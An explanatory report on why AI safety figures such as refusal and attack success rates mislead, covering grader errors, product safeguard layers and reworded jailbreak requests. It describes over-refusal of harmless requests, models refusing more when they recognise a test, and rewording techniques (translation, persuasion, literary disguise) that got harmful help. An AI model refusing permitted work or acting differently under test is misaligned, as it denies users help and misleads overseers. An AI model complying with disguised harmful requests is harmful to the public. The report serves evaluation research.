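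These results show that recognising a safety test can raise a model's refusal rate. They don't show how much of any published rate comes from this, because the effect depends on how often the model recognises the developer's own prompts and how far below 100% its refusal rate would otherwise be. Subtracting 13.8 points from a score of 99% therefore wouldn't reliably give the true rate. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also distinguishes awareness that a model writes down from awareness that it doesn't, so searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested could miss some cases.

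### Who marks the answers

The crudest grader searches for stock refusal phrases, so it counts a reply that apologises and then answers as a refusal. A language model that answers yes or no to the question "Is this reply harmful?" can take the content into account, but it may still only detect refusals, as the grader in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) did. The paper reports a check of that grader on harmless prompts, where any verdict of "harmful" had to be a mistake. The grader made that mistake on 61% to 70% of them, depending on the model that wrote the replies. On harmful prompts, its attack success rate matched one minus the refusal rate to within a percentage point.

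*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four graders on 596 replies that people had already labelled. One was a classifier trained for this task, and the others were small chat models given short instructions. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the attack success rate each grader would have reported for the same replies.

| Grader | Share of harmful replies it caught | Share of its "harmful" verdicts that were right | Attack success rate |
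|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

A developer that used the last of these graders could report a 3% attack success rate when nearly half the replies were harmful. The big labs use much stronger graders, and Gao did not tune the instructions, so the table can't be used to estimate the errors in their model cards. It does show how much the reported rate can depend on the choice of grader, which papers often describe in one line.

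Gao then put a single sentence of refusal in front of harmful replies that the graders had caught. The chat models changed their verdict to harmless in 39% to 88% of cases, while the classifier almost never did. Other classifiers change their verdicts more easily. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested three refusal sentences on one called WildGuard. For 37.7% of the harmful replies, at least one of the three turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, compared with 0.7% for neutral sentences. This is probably because all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data are labelled "unharmful". A grader with this weakness would miss the typical failures of Mythos 5.1, in which a refusal is followed by harmful help.

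Larger graders make mistakes in both directions too:

- *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a model grader with human experts on 270 replies. The grader missed harm in 26 of them and raised about 10 false alarms.
- *SARSteer* (2025) did the same with 500 replies and found the opposite pattern, with three misses and 43 false alarms.
- *MultiBreak* (2026) had two recent graders score the same attacks on two small models, and their attack success rates differed by about 30%.

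Developers' own model cards can also contain scoring errors. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hate in its April card, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The company left the score in the table and explained the error in a note.

### Counting partial help

A yes-or-no grader also has to put partial answers somewhere. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, ran 3,312 test cases on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of them harmful requests in some disguise. Their grader placed each reply on a scale from 0 to 3:

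| Level | What the reply gives | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | 0 |
| 1 | A refusal with some specific details | 0.33 |
| 2 | Most of what the user asked for | 0.67 |
| 3 | A full answer | 1 |

Counting only full answers gives an attack success rate of 22.6%, but under that rule a reply with most of the requested information counts the same as a refusal. Averaging the weights gives a weighted attack success rate of 52.7%. The models refused completely in only about 29% of cases, so about 71% of replies gave away something. The same replies can therefore produce a figure of 23%, 53% or 71%, depending on how partial answers are counted.

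The 52.7% is an average severity, not the share of attacks that worked. It depends on weights that count most of an answer as two thirds of a full one, although for some requests only the missing part matters, and for others a first hint is enough. The grades are also debatable. One reply at level 3 was an outline for *detecting* misinformation campaigns, which the grader considered detailed enough to misuse but another grader might have considered safe. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample of 100. It was also one of the three models tested and was rated the safest, which raises a concern about bias, though the researchers tried to limit this by not showing the grader the original request.

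### A 3% error and a 1% failure rate

A grader error rate of a few per cent matters little for a model that fails half the time, but it matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful help in 100 of 10,000 replies, a true failure rate of 1%, and the grader misjudges 3% of harmful replies and 3% of harmless ones.

- Of the 100 harmful replies, it catches 97.
- Of the 9,900 harmless replies, it flags 297 by mistake.

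The grader flags 394 replies as failures, or 3.9%, which is almost four times the true rate of 1%. Three out of four flagged replies are harmless. If the developer halved the true failure rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 3.9% to 3.5%, because most of the flagged replies would still be the grader's mistakes.

In general, if *p* is the true failure rate, *m* the share of harmful replies that the grader misses and *f* the share of harmless replies that it flags,

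reported failure rate = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*

When the true failure rate *p* is small, the reported rate is close to *p* + *f*, where *f* is the grader's false alarm rate. False alarms then affect the reported rate more than misses do, and the model looks worse than it is. If there are no false alarms, misses make the model look better than it is. For example, a grader that missed every failure in which the model refuses and then answers anyway could bring a 1% failure rate close to zero if most failures took that form.

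Solving the equation for *p* requires a very precise estimate of *f*. If the reported rate is 3.94% and *f* is 3%, the true rate is 1%. If *f* is really 3.5%, the true rate is about 0.5%. A check on a few hundred replies can't estimate *f* precisely enough to distinguish these cases. As a simpler correction, Gao suggests multiplying the attack success rate by the share of the grader's "harmful" verdicts that are right, but that share has to come from the same data. The HarmBench classifier was right 83.5% of the time in a sample where nearly half the replies were harmful, but it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. In a set with a 1% failure rate, nearly all its "harmful" verdicts would be wrong.

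The deployment simulation is the extreme case. A grader that flagged 3% of harmless replies would wrongly report about 3,000 violations in 100,000 turns. The grader behind the forecast of 8.6 must therefore flag harmless replies far less often, but several of the 8.6 could still be mistakes. OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

### Refusing harmless requests

Even an accurate grader cannot correct for a test that contains only harmful requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests in encoded form. This could mean that it detected the harm through the encoding or that it refused anything encoded that way. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing it on harmless requests in the same form.

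Models that refuse harmful prompts at the same rate can differ widely on safe ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same safety examples but with different answers. The first version's training answers began with a stock refusal and then explained the reason, while the second's gave only the reason. Both versions complied with 2% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. On the safe questions in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, the first complied with 39% and the second with 71%. The first also refused to answer a question about how to blow up a balloon.

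The more helpful version complied with slightly more of a second list of harmful requests, 6% compared with 2% for the other version. Trade-offs like this are the reason to report both rates for the same version of the model under the same settings.

The over-refusal rate depends just as much on the choice of prompts and grader. Questions about balloons are hard cases, and an ordinary user may rarely have trouble with a model that fails many of them. Kim and Kim also counted partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures to comply. A grader that counted only outright refusals would have made both versions seem more helpful.

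## Model alone or full product: which version the figure describes

Most refusal rates in model cards describe the trained model alone. People usually reach the model through a product such as ChatGPT, which adds other protections, so fewer harmful answers may get through than the published rate implies. The same model can also run without some of those protections, and a rate measured on the full product would then overstate its safety.

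### The layers between a user and an answer

Refusal tests nearly always measure the trained model. Its developer has taught it to decline certain requests, and that training stays in place wherever the model is used unless someone removes it.

A company can add a system prompt with safety instructions, but a programmer who uses the model through the API can write a different one or use none. Anthropic gives its main figures both with the claude.ai system prompt and without a system prompt. When it tested Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent, it used the system prompt from its Claude Code product, and the model refused 90.3% of malicious requests.

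Classifiers are separate programs that check the user's prompts or the model's output. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes two such systems. The first, used for higher-risk cases, monitors patterns inside the model as it generates text. If the patterns suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check reviews the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The second system covers all conversations. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model checks those and blocks high-risk answers.

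Some products pass a blocked request to a weaker model. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag. OpenAI lets users of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT and Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model.

Account monitoring works over longer periods. If an account's requests form a worrying pattern, OpenAI can restrict the account, ban it, or switch it to a stricter refusal policy that Astra learned in training. The same model may therefore answer a question from one person and refuse it from another.

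| Layer | What it does | Does a published refusal rate include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Declines the request itself | Yes |
| System prompt | Gives the model instructions before the conversation | Sometimes |
| Input and output classifiers | Block a request or an answer | Usually not |
| Fallback | Passes a flagged request to another model | Usually not |
| Account monitoring | Restricts or bans a user after repeated misuse | No |

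There are exceptions. OpenAI tested Astra on standards for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place, and Anthropic's tests of prompt injection include the fallback to Opus 4.8. A single card can therefore contain figures for several versions of the product.

OpenAI's cybersecurity results for Astra also describe two versions, neither of which ordinary ChatGPT users have. On its page about Astra's development, OpenAI notes that its results for finding and exploiting software flaws describe Astra with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for approved security professionals. The Astra card's 91.5% score for cybersecurity jailbreaks comes from the model without production safeguards.

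### When the product is safer than the figure

OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, and says in both cards that its production safeguards make harmful help much harder to get. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood only 5.8% of the static jailbreaks on high-risk biology, but in ChatGPT a classifier might have blocked many of the other 94.2%.

The July card for GPT-5.6 shows how a product can change while the model's score barely moves. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, where attackers adapt over a conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 Thinking. But OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The tenfold increase doesn't measure safety, because some of the blocked activity was probably harmless. OpenAI offers the retry option for that reason.

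Readers can't calculate the product's failure rate from the separate rates for its layers. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 100 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and a classifier misses 100 of the same 1,000. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, about 10 prompts, or 1%, get past both. If both fail on the same 100 prompts, the product fails 10% of the time and the classifier adds nothing. If the classifier catches every prompt the model fails on, the product has no failures.

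A carefully disguised request might well fool both the model and the classifiers. OpenAI tries to prevent this in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that their mistakes are less likely to coincide. A tester has to run the same attacks on the complete system to find out whether that works.

OpenAI built the two-stage monitor for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it should have little effect on hate speech or gore. The gap between the model and the product is therefore probably widest for biology and cybersecurity, and a score for extremism may be closer to what users get.

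### When the model alone looks better

Leaving out the classifiers makes over-refusal figures look better. Without production safeguards, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the benign prompts in Anthropic's test on the API. In *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the newsletter The Batch reported much higher refusal rates from outside testers who used the full product in 2026. The product refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks. The testing company Vals AI saw refusal rates of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions.

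These questions were more technical than most of Anthropic's benign prompts, so the classifiers may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic has since adjusted the classifiers and expects Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. But a scientist who read only the over-refusal rate would not have known that the product might decline most of their questions.

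Fallback makes the results harder to interpret because the same question can get a refusal in one place and an answer in another. Through the API, a flagged question to Fable 5 produced a refusal unless the tester had turned fallback on. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered the question instead. Claude Code recorded the change of model in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the answers could have credited them to the wrong model.

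Vals AI published its scores with and without a fallback model. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when those refusals counted as failures. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions. In a test with harmful prompts, the same fallback could produce a refusal rate that partly reflects Opus 4.8's behavior but is reported under Fable's name alone.

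### One model, two products

Anthropic sells one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under two names. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and its classifiers block high-risk requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is for vetted people and organisations, and Anthropic relaxes some of those blocks for them. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The safeguards make a large difference. With all of them off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against an outdated version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. Anthropic didn't report a score for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers flagged its cybersecurity tests so consistently that the results would have been nearly the same as Opus 4.8's.

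In the card's chapter on harmful requests, the two names have another meaning. Where Anthropic separates them there, "Mythos 5.1" means the model on the API with no system prompt, and "Fable 5.1" means the same model on claude.ai, with a system prompt. Neither set of results includes the production classifiers. In conversations about self-harm, Mythos scored 60% and Fable 94%. The system prompt was the only difference between them, though a reader could easily attribute the gap to Fable's extra safeguards.

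On single harmful prompts, the system prompt raised the harmless response rate from 94.67% to 99.53%. The table shows this effect more clearly as a number of failures, calculated from the rates in Anthropic's card.

| Model | Failures per 1,000 harmful prompts, API | Failures per 1,000, claude.ai | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 53 | 5 | 11-fold |
| Fable 5 | 31 | 5 | 7-fold |
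| Sonnet 5 | 33 | 8 | 4-fold |
| Opus 5 | 37 | 15 | 2.5-fold |

The models' ranking also depends on which version is tested. Opus 5 fails less often than Fable 5.1 on the API with no system prompt, but about three times as often on claude.ai. In its earlier card for Opus 5, Anthropic had also found that the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single prompts and in conversations.

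Anthropic can easily change the claude.ai system prompt, and did so shortly before launch. Because the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, Anthropic added an instruction not to describe self-harm as effective, even if the user does. This helped, but didn't fully solve the problem. A score on claude.ai therefore applies to only one version of the prompt as well as one version of the model. Anthropic ran its tests with a version it calls near-final.

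Companies that build products on the API don't get these instructions automatically. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable ones, but the 99.53% figure is not evidence about products without them.

### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's December 2, 2026 report shows most clearly why it matters which layers a tester switches on. In one of its tests, Advanced Screening Evasion, SecureBio asks an AI agent to get around the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders to avoid making dangerous sequences. SecureBio uses the test to measure ability, but also records how often the model refuses.

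OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model three weeks before the public release. SecureBio tested several variants, including a "railfree" one that had no biological safeguards in either the model or the surrounding system. OpenAI did not intend to release that variant.

| Variant | Model's own safeguards | Biology classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | Off | Off | 0% |
| Early variant | On | Off | 2.1% |
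| Updated variant | On | Off | 100% |
| Three production configurations | On | On | 100% |

The 2.1% was surprising because earlier pre-release models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in the test even with the classifiers off. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6.

If SecureBio had tested only the production configurations, it would have reported 100% throughout. That figure would have been correct, but readers could not have told from it whether the model alone refused everything or almost nothing. They also would not have seen the change since GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI would have had less reason to fix the model before release.

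A headline that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses 2% of requests to evade DNA screening would have been the opposite mistake, because the figure describes a variant that the public never used. It would also have grouped all the other replies together, although in some the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one before helping. SecureBio accepts that this substitution can reduce the direct risk, but notes that someone could apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

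OpenAI already knew that the model had failed this test when the updated variant scored 100%. The score shows that OpenAI fixed the failure on this test, but it doesn't show whether the model also refuses similar requests in other forms.

Outsiders often can't compare the model alone with the full product, because they can't switch the safeguard layers on and off. The biology software company LatchBio notes in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* that different safeguards look like the same block to an API user. Products with similar refusal rates may depend on quite different layers. LatchBio found that Grok 4.6's biology refusals came mainly from the model, unlike those of the other models it had assessed.

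### Does only the product matter?

Readers could reasonably object that only the product's rate matters, because the public can't use a model without its safeguards. The Batch made a similar point about tests of ability, writing that a score without the classifiers describes "a version of Claude Fable 5 the public can’t reach". OpenAI's reasoning about biological weapons also supports the objection. The company is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps, and each request gives the safeguards another chance to intervene.

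A test of the full product shows what a member of the public can get from ChatGPT today better than a test of the model alone, provided it includes attackers who try to get past the classifiers as well as the model.

SecureBio gives two reasons why the model's own refusals still matter: an attacker might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and a developer might switch them off for trusted users. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a program to prove a software flaw is exploitable with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, which gives trusted access. Security teams need this kind of help, and the access has limits. Even with it, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader set of advanced cybersecurity tasks. But if a thief took over an approved account, the refusal rate for ordinary users would be a poor guide to what the thief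 could do.

Other companies may also serve the model without the developer's classifiers, or with weaker ones. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, notes that anyone can download and modify open weights. The developer of an open-weight model therefore cannot make users keep any safeguards outside the model. Modifying the weights may even disable the trained refusals, as it did in research that *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) cites.

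A low refusal rate for the model alone can also be deliberate. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, anything Anthropic trains the model to refuse is also unavailable to the approved scientists who use Mythos. A developer with such customers has a reason to train the model to refuse less and rely more on classifiers, which it can adjust for each group. The product may be just as safe for the public, but its safety then depends more on the classifiers and on the developer's judgement about whom to trust.

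The research organisation GovAI recommends in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that developers report on safeguards for each major way they offer a model, instead of once per model. Some testers already state which version they tested. The UK's AI Security Institute says in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it disabled the cybersecurity safeguards and that its results do not reflect public deployment.

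Figures for the full product also go out of date faster, because a company can change a classifier without releasing a new model. SecureBio has a separate set of 542 dangerous and benign biology prompts called BioTIER. While SecureBio was finishing its paper, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, Google added blocks to the API for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the paper, refusals of dangerous prompts then rose by almost 30%, while refusals of benign prompts did not change.

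SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. A chart in its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most models' scores stayed flat between October 6 and November 5, 2026, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. An adjusted classifier is a likely cause, though it could have been another change to the system around the model. Two buyers who tested that product a month apart, in October and November, would have formed quite different impressions of how useful it is for biology.

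## What happens when the same request is reworded

The refusal rate in a model card usually describes one wording of each request. Researchers can test how much the rate depends on that wording by rewriting harmful requests, often ones the model has refused, without changing their aim. They may paraphrase or translate a request, change its tense or style, encode it, add an argument for answering, or hide it inside another task. Then they send the new versions to the model and count how many of its responses change.

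The results give two figures, the average refusal rate over all the versions and the share of requests that the model answers in at least one version. Suppose a tester writes 10 versions of each of 100 requests, and the model refuses 950 of the 1,000 prompts, for an average refusal rate of 95%. If the 50 harmful answers all belong to the same five requests, the model has helped with 5% of the requests, but if they belong to 50 different requests, it has helped with half.

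### GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o

In January 2026 Heverin published an experiment on rewording requests to two OpenAI models. The requests were for material such as ransomware text, malware code and code for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Heverin kept only requests that the model had refused, and wrote 25 versions of each without looking at how the model answered the others. The versions gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail requested, added limits, or made the request hypothetical or more abstract. Heverin then sorted the responses by hand, counting both partial and full compliance as refusal escapes.

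| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original requests, all refused | 66 | 65 |
| Responses to reworded versions | 1,649 | 1,625 |
| Refusals | 94.72% | 95.63% |
| Partial compliance | 1.70% | 0.98% |
| Full compliance | 3.58% | 3.38% |
| Requests with at least one escape | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| The same share if escapes were independent | 74% | 67% |

Both models refused more than 94% of the reworded prompts, but almost a third of the requests got through in at least one version. GPT-4.1 refused all 25 versions of 45 of the 66 requests. The other 21 got through 87 times in total, or in about four versions each on average.

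The last row of the table, calculated from Heverin's rates, shows what would happen if every version of every request had the same chance *p* of an escape, regardless of the others. The share of requests with at least one escape would then be

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵

For GPT-4.1, *p* is 5.28%, which gives an expected share of 74%. The observed share is less than half of that, since some requests get through much more easily than others. This clustering always lowers the share because a higher *p* adds little to a request that already has a high chance of at least one escape, while a request with a *p* of zero never gets through.

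The average refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of the share of requests that ever get through. With the same 87 escapes and the same refusal rate, GPT-4.1 could have helped with anywhere from four to all 66 requests.

What the user asked for mattered much more than how they asked.

| Output requested | Escapes, GPT-4.1 | Escapes, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware text, such as ransom notes | 24.0% | 16.0% |
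| Keylogger code | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| Other or mixed | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Malware code | 0% | 0% |

The kind of rewording had a statistically significant but small effect on the outcome. The association was 0.088 for GPT-4.1 and 0.079 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). A test made up mostly of requests for malware code would have made both models seem almost unaffected by rewording.

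Heverin calls the study exploratory. It began with requests that the models had refused, so rewording them could only lower the refusal rate. An ordinary test set also contains requests that the model answers at first, and it will refuse some of those when they are reworded.

### When the average stays level

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested five models on 370 harmful requests, which were included regardless of whether the models refused them. Each model received every request in its original wording and in four others: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. The table shows how often the models gave harmful help. The second and fourth columns of figures are calculated from the paper's rates for each wording.

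| Model | Original wording | Average of all five | At least one of the five | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 12.4% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 16.8% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% | 58% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was safer on average with the reworded requests than with the originals, but the share of requests it helped with at least once was nearly twice the share it helped with in the original wording. It looks safer than Gemini 2.5 Flash when judged by the average, but less safe when judged by the share of requests helped with at least once. Across the five models, between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in another.

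Zhou and colleagues compared each new wording with the original for each model and found a significant difference in six of the 20 comparisons. In five of the six, the new wording reduced harmful help. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where the responses to 24 requests changed from safe to unsafe and the responses to two changed from unsafe to safe. The tests could easily have missed smaller effects, since few requests changed in any one comparison.

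Harmful help sometimes fell even when a model refused less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests and 58.6% of the Chinese translations, but its rate of harmful help also fell, from 14.9% to 7.8%. Part of the reason may be that the researchers cut responses off at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which could have removed harmful details from longer answers.

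A statistical test on overall scores can miss changes in how a model responds to individual requests. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) describes an experiment in which a grading model scores each response from 1 (extremely harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). The researchers then compare a model with itself under different prompts, using a Mann–Whitney test to check whether one set of scores tends to be higher than the other. The five-point scale can record partial help, and the test shows whether a shift is larger than chance would explain. But if ten requests moved from 1 to 5 and ten others from 5 to 1, the two sets of scores would be identical and the test would find no difference.

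Rewording also affects harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment with XSTest's safe questions. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of the questions got an answer in the original wording and a refusal in at least one other. The models' decisions seem sensitive to wording in general. The rates for harmful and harmless requests are not directly comparable, because the requests covered different topics.

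### Older rewordings on newer models

Early studies found larger effects. Zhou and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data got past GPT-4 about 79% of the time. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion showed that rewriting a request in the past tense could be enough to get an answer. SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests from the same period, made such comparisons more systematic by including each request rewritten in 20 styles.

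*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on all 20 styles. The table shows the share of requests the models fulfilled, as judged by SORRY-Bench's own grader.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17.0% | 18.2% | 23.2% | 13.1% |
| Average of 20 styles | 13.4% | 19.7% | 21.0% | 32.8% |
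| Six writing styles | 19.3% | 19.9% | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| Five persuasion styles | 17.0% | 45.1% | 47.9% | 82.8% |
| Four codes | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Five translations | 9.8% | 9.1% | 7.1% | 18.3% |
| Worst single style | 26.1% | 57.6% | 58.5% | 91.5% |

Rewording barely changes the average failure rates of the two Claude models, mainly because high rates for persuasion offset low rates for codes and translations. A tester who used only the persuasion styles would conclude that rewording more than doubles Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate, while one who left them out would conclude that rewording makes the model safer.

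Ranking the models by their responses to the original wording is also misleading. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that anyone can download, fulfilled the smallest share of the original requests, but it fulfilled more than nine in ten when they were reworded in the style that got the most compliance from it.

The low rates for coded requests are not good evidence of refusal, because a model that can't decode a request can't help with it. The scoring is also a problem, because Latif and colleagues decoded every response before grading it, even if it wasn't in code. If a model understood the coded request and answered in plain English, decoding would have turned its answer into nonsense, which the grader would have counted as safe.

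These figures also depend heavily on the grader. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded responses to the original requests, the rates were between 3.4% and 5.5% for the three commercial models and 5.7% for Qwen. The differences between styles are more informative than the percentages, because the same grader scored all the styles.

### Requests disguised as humanities exercises

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (April 2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues tested 31 models on harmful requests reworded well beyond paraphrase. They took the requests from AILuminate, a public safety test, and had DeepSeek V3.2 rewrite them in five styles drawn from literature, philosophy and related fields. Each rewritten prompt also gave the tested model an interpretive task, such as analysing a story, whose answer would contain the harmful material.

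The attack success rate was 3.84% for the original requests. For the rewritten ones it ranged from 36.8% to 65.0%, depending on the style, and the overall rate was 55.75%. (The paper's detailed results give 55.14% for rewritten prompts alone.) Testing only the original requests would therefore have suggested a refusal rate of around 96%, even though the models failed more than half the time when the same aims were disguised by rewriting.

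The models differed enormously:

| Model | Attack success rate, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.0% |

This experiment shows that disguising a request can be very effective, even in a single prompt written without knowledge of the particular model. It doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the prompts changed both the wording and the task. A model may refuse a request written as a story but comply when it is also asked to analyse the story.

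### Models whose refusals held

Some refusals held up when requests were reworded. In the humanities test, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful help with any of the rewritten requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek V3.2 gave harmful help with 90.7% of them. Across all topics, the three Anthropic models together gave harmful help with 16.73% of rewritten requests, only 14 points above their rate for the original requests. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, GPT-5.5 was the most stable of the three commercial models. Slang increased its compliance rate more than any other style did, but only by nine points.

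But some of GPT-5.5's stability may come from the system around the model rather than the model's training. When Latif and colleagues ran the original SORRY-Bench requests for their other grader, about a fifth of GPT-5.5's responses were empty or blocked by OpenAI, and the researchers counted these as safe. This would account for part of the stability if it also happened with the rewritten requests.

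Resistance to one kind of rewording also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Anthropic's models did best in the humanities test, but persuasion worked far better on Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 than on GPT-5.5. The humanities test used different versions, so the contrast could partly reflect changes in the models. Still, a developer that tested only one kind of rewording could get a flattering result by luck.

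### Why wording changes the answer

Galisai and colleagues use two explanations that Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed in 2023. The first is that safety training covers fewer kinds of text than a model can understand. A model may learn to refuse blunt requests in modern English but still understand theological prose. The second is that models are trained both to refuse harmful requests and to complete the tasks they are given, and these aims can conflict. A prompt that sets an elaborate task strengthens the model's tendency to complete it.

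Neither explanation settles whether a model fails to detect the harm in a reworded request or detects it and answers anyway. The response looks the same either way. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for the difference inside three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages and grouped the languages by how common they are on the web.

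| Languages | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|
| 10 common ones, such as English and Chinese | 87.9% |
| 7 less common ones, such as Thai and Hebrew | 78.9% |
| 6 rare ones, such as Swahili and Khmer | 43.9% |

A model converts each prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes the text. Aziz and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful prompts in the common languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave them a direction from harmless to harmful, and they could score any prompt by how far its activations lay along it.

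To check that the direction affects refusal, the researchers removed it from the models' activations. Refusals of harmful prompts in the common languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and to below 15% in the other two models.

They then scored the prompts in the rarer languages. In most of these languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt still outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, so the models' activations contained information about the harm even where refusals had dropped sharply. But harmful prompts generally scored lower than in the common languages, and fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. When the researchers artificially raised the scores, many of the refusals came back.

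Aziz and colleagues used this finding to try a repair. They built a small classifier that reads the activations, and adjusted its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each rare language. If the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, they added the direction; otherwise they removed it. Refusals of harmful prompts in the rare languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%.

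Detecting harm but failing to refuse doesn't explain every failure. After the researchers added the direction, most of Gemma's remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless, while about two thirds of Qwen's were prompts it had labelled harmful. A classifier that can read harmfulness from the activations also shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it. The experiment changed only the language of the prompts, and slang, persuasion and literary disguise may work differently. The earlier finding that removing words like "steal" gets more answers suggests that models sometimes do miss the harm.

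In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show why a small change in wording can have a large effect. Because responses are partly random, each prompt has some probability of getting a harmful answer, though that probability may be too small to notice. To estimate it without running each prompt thousands of times, they altered the model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

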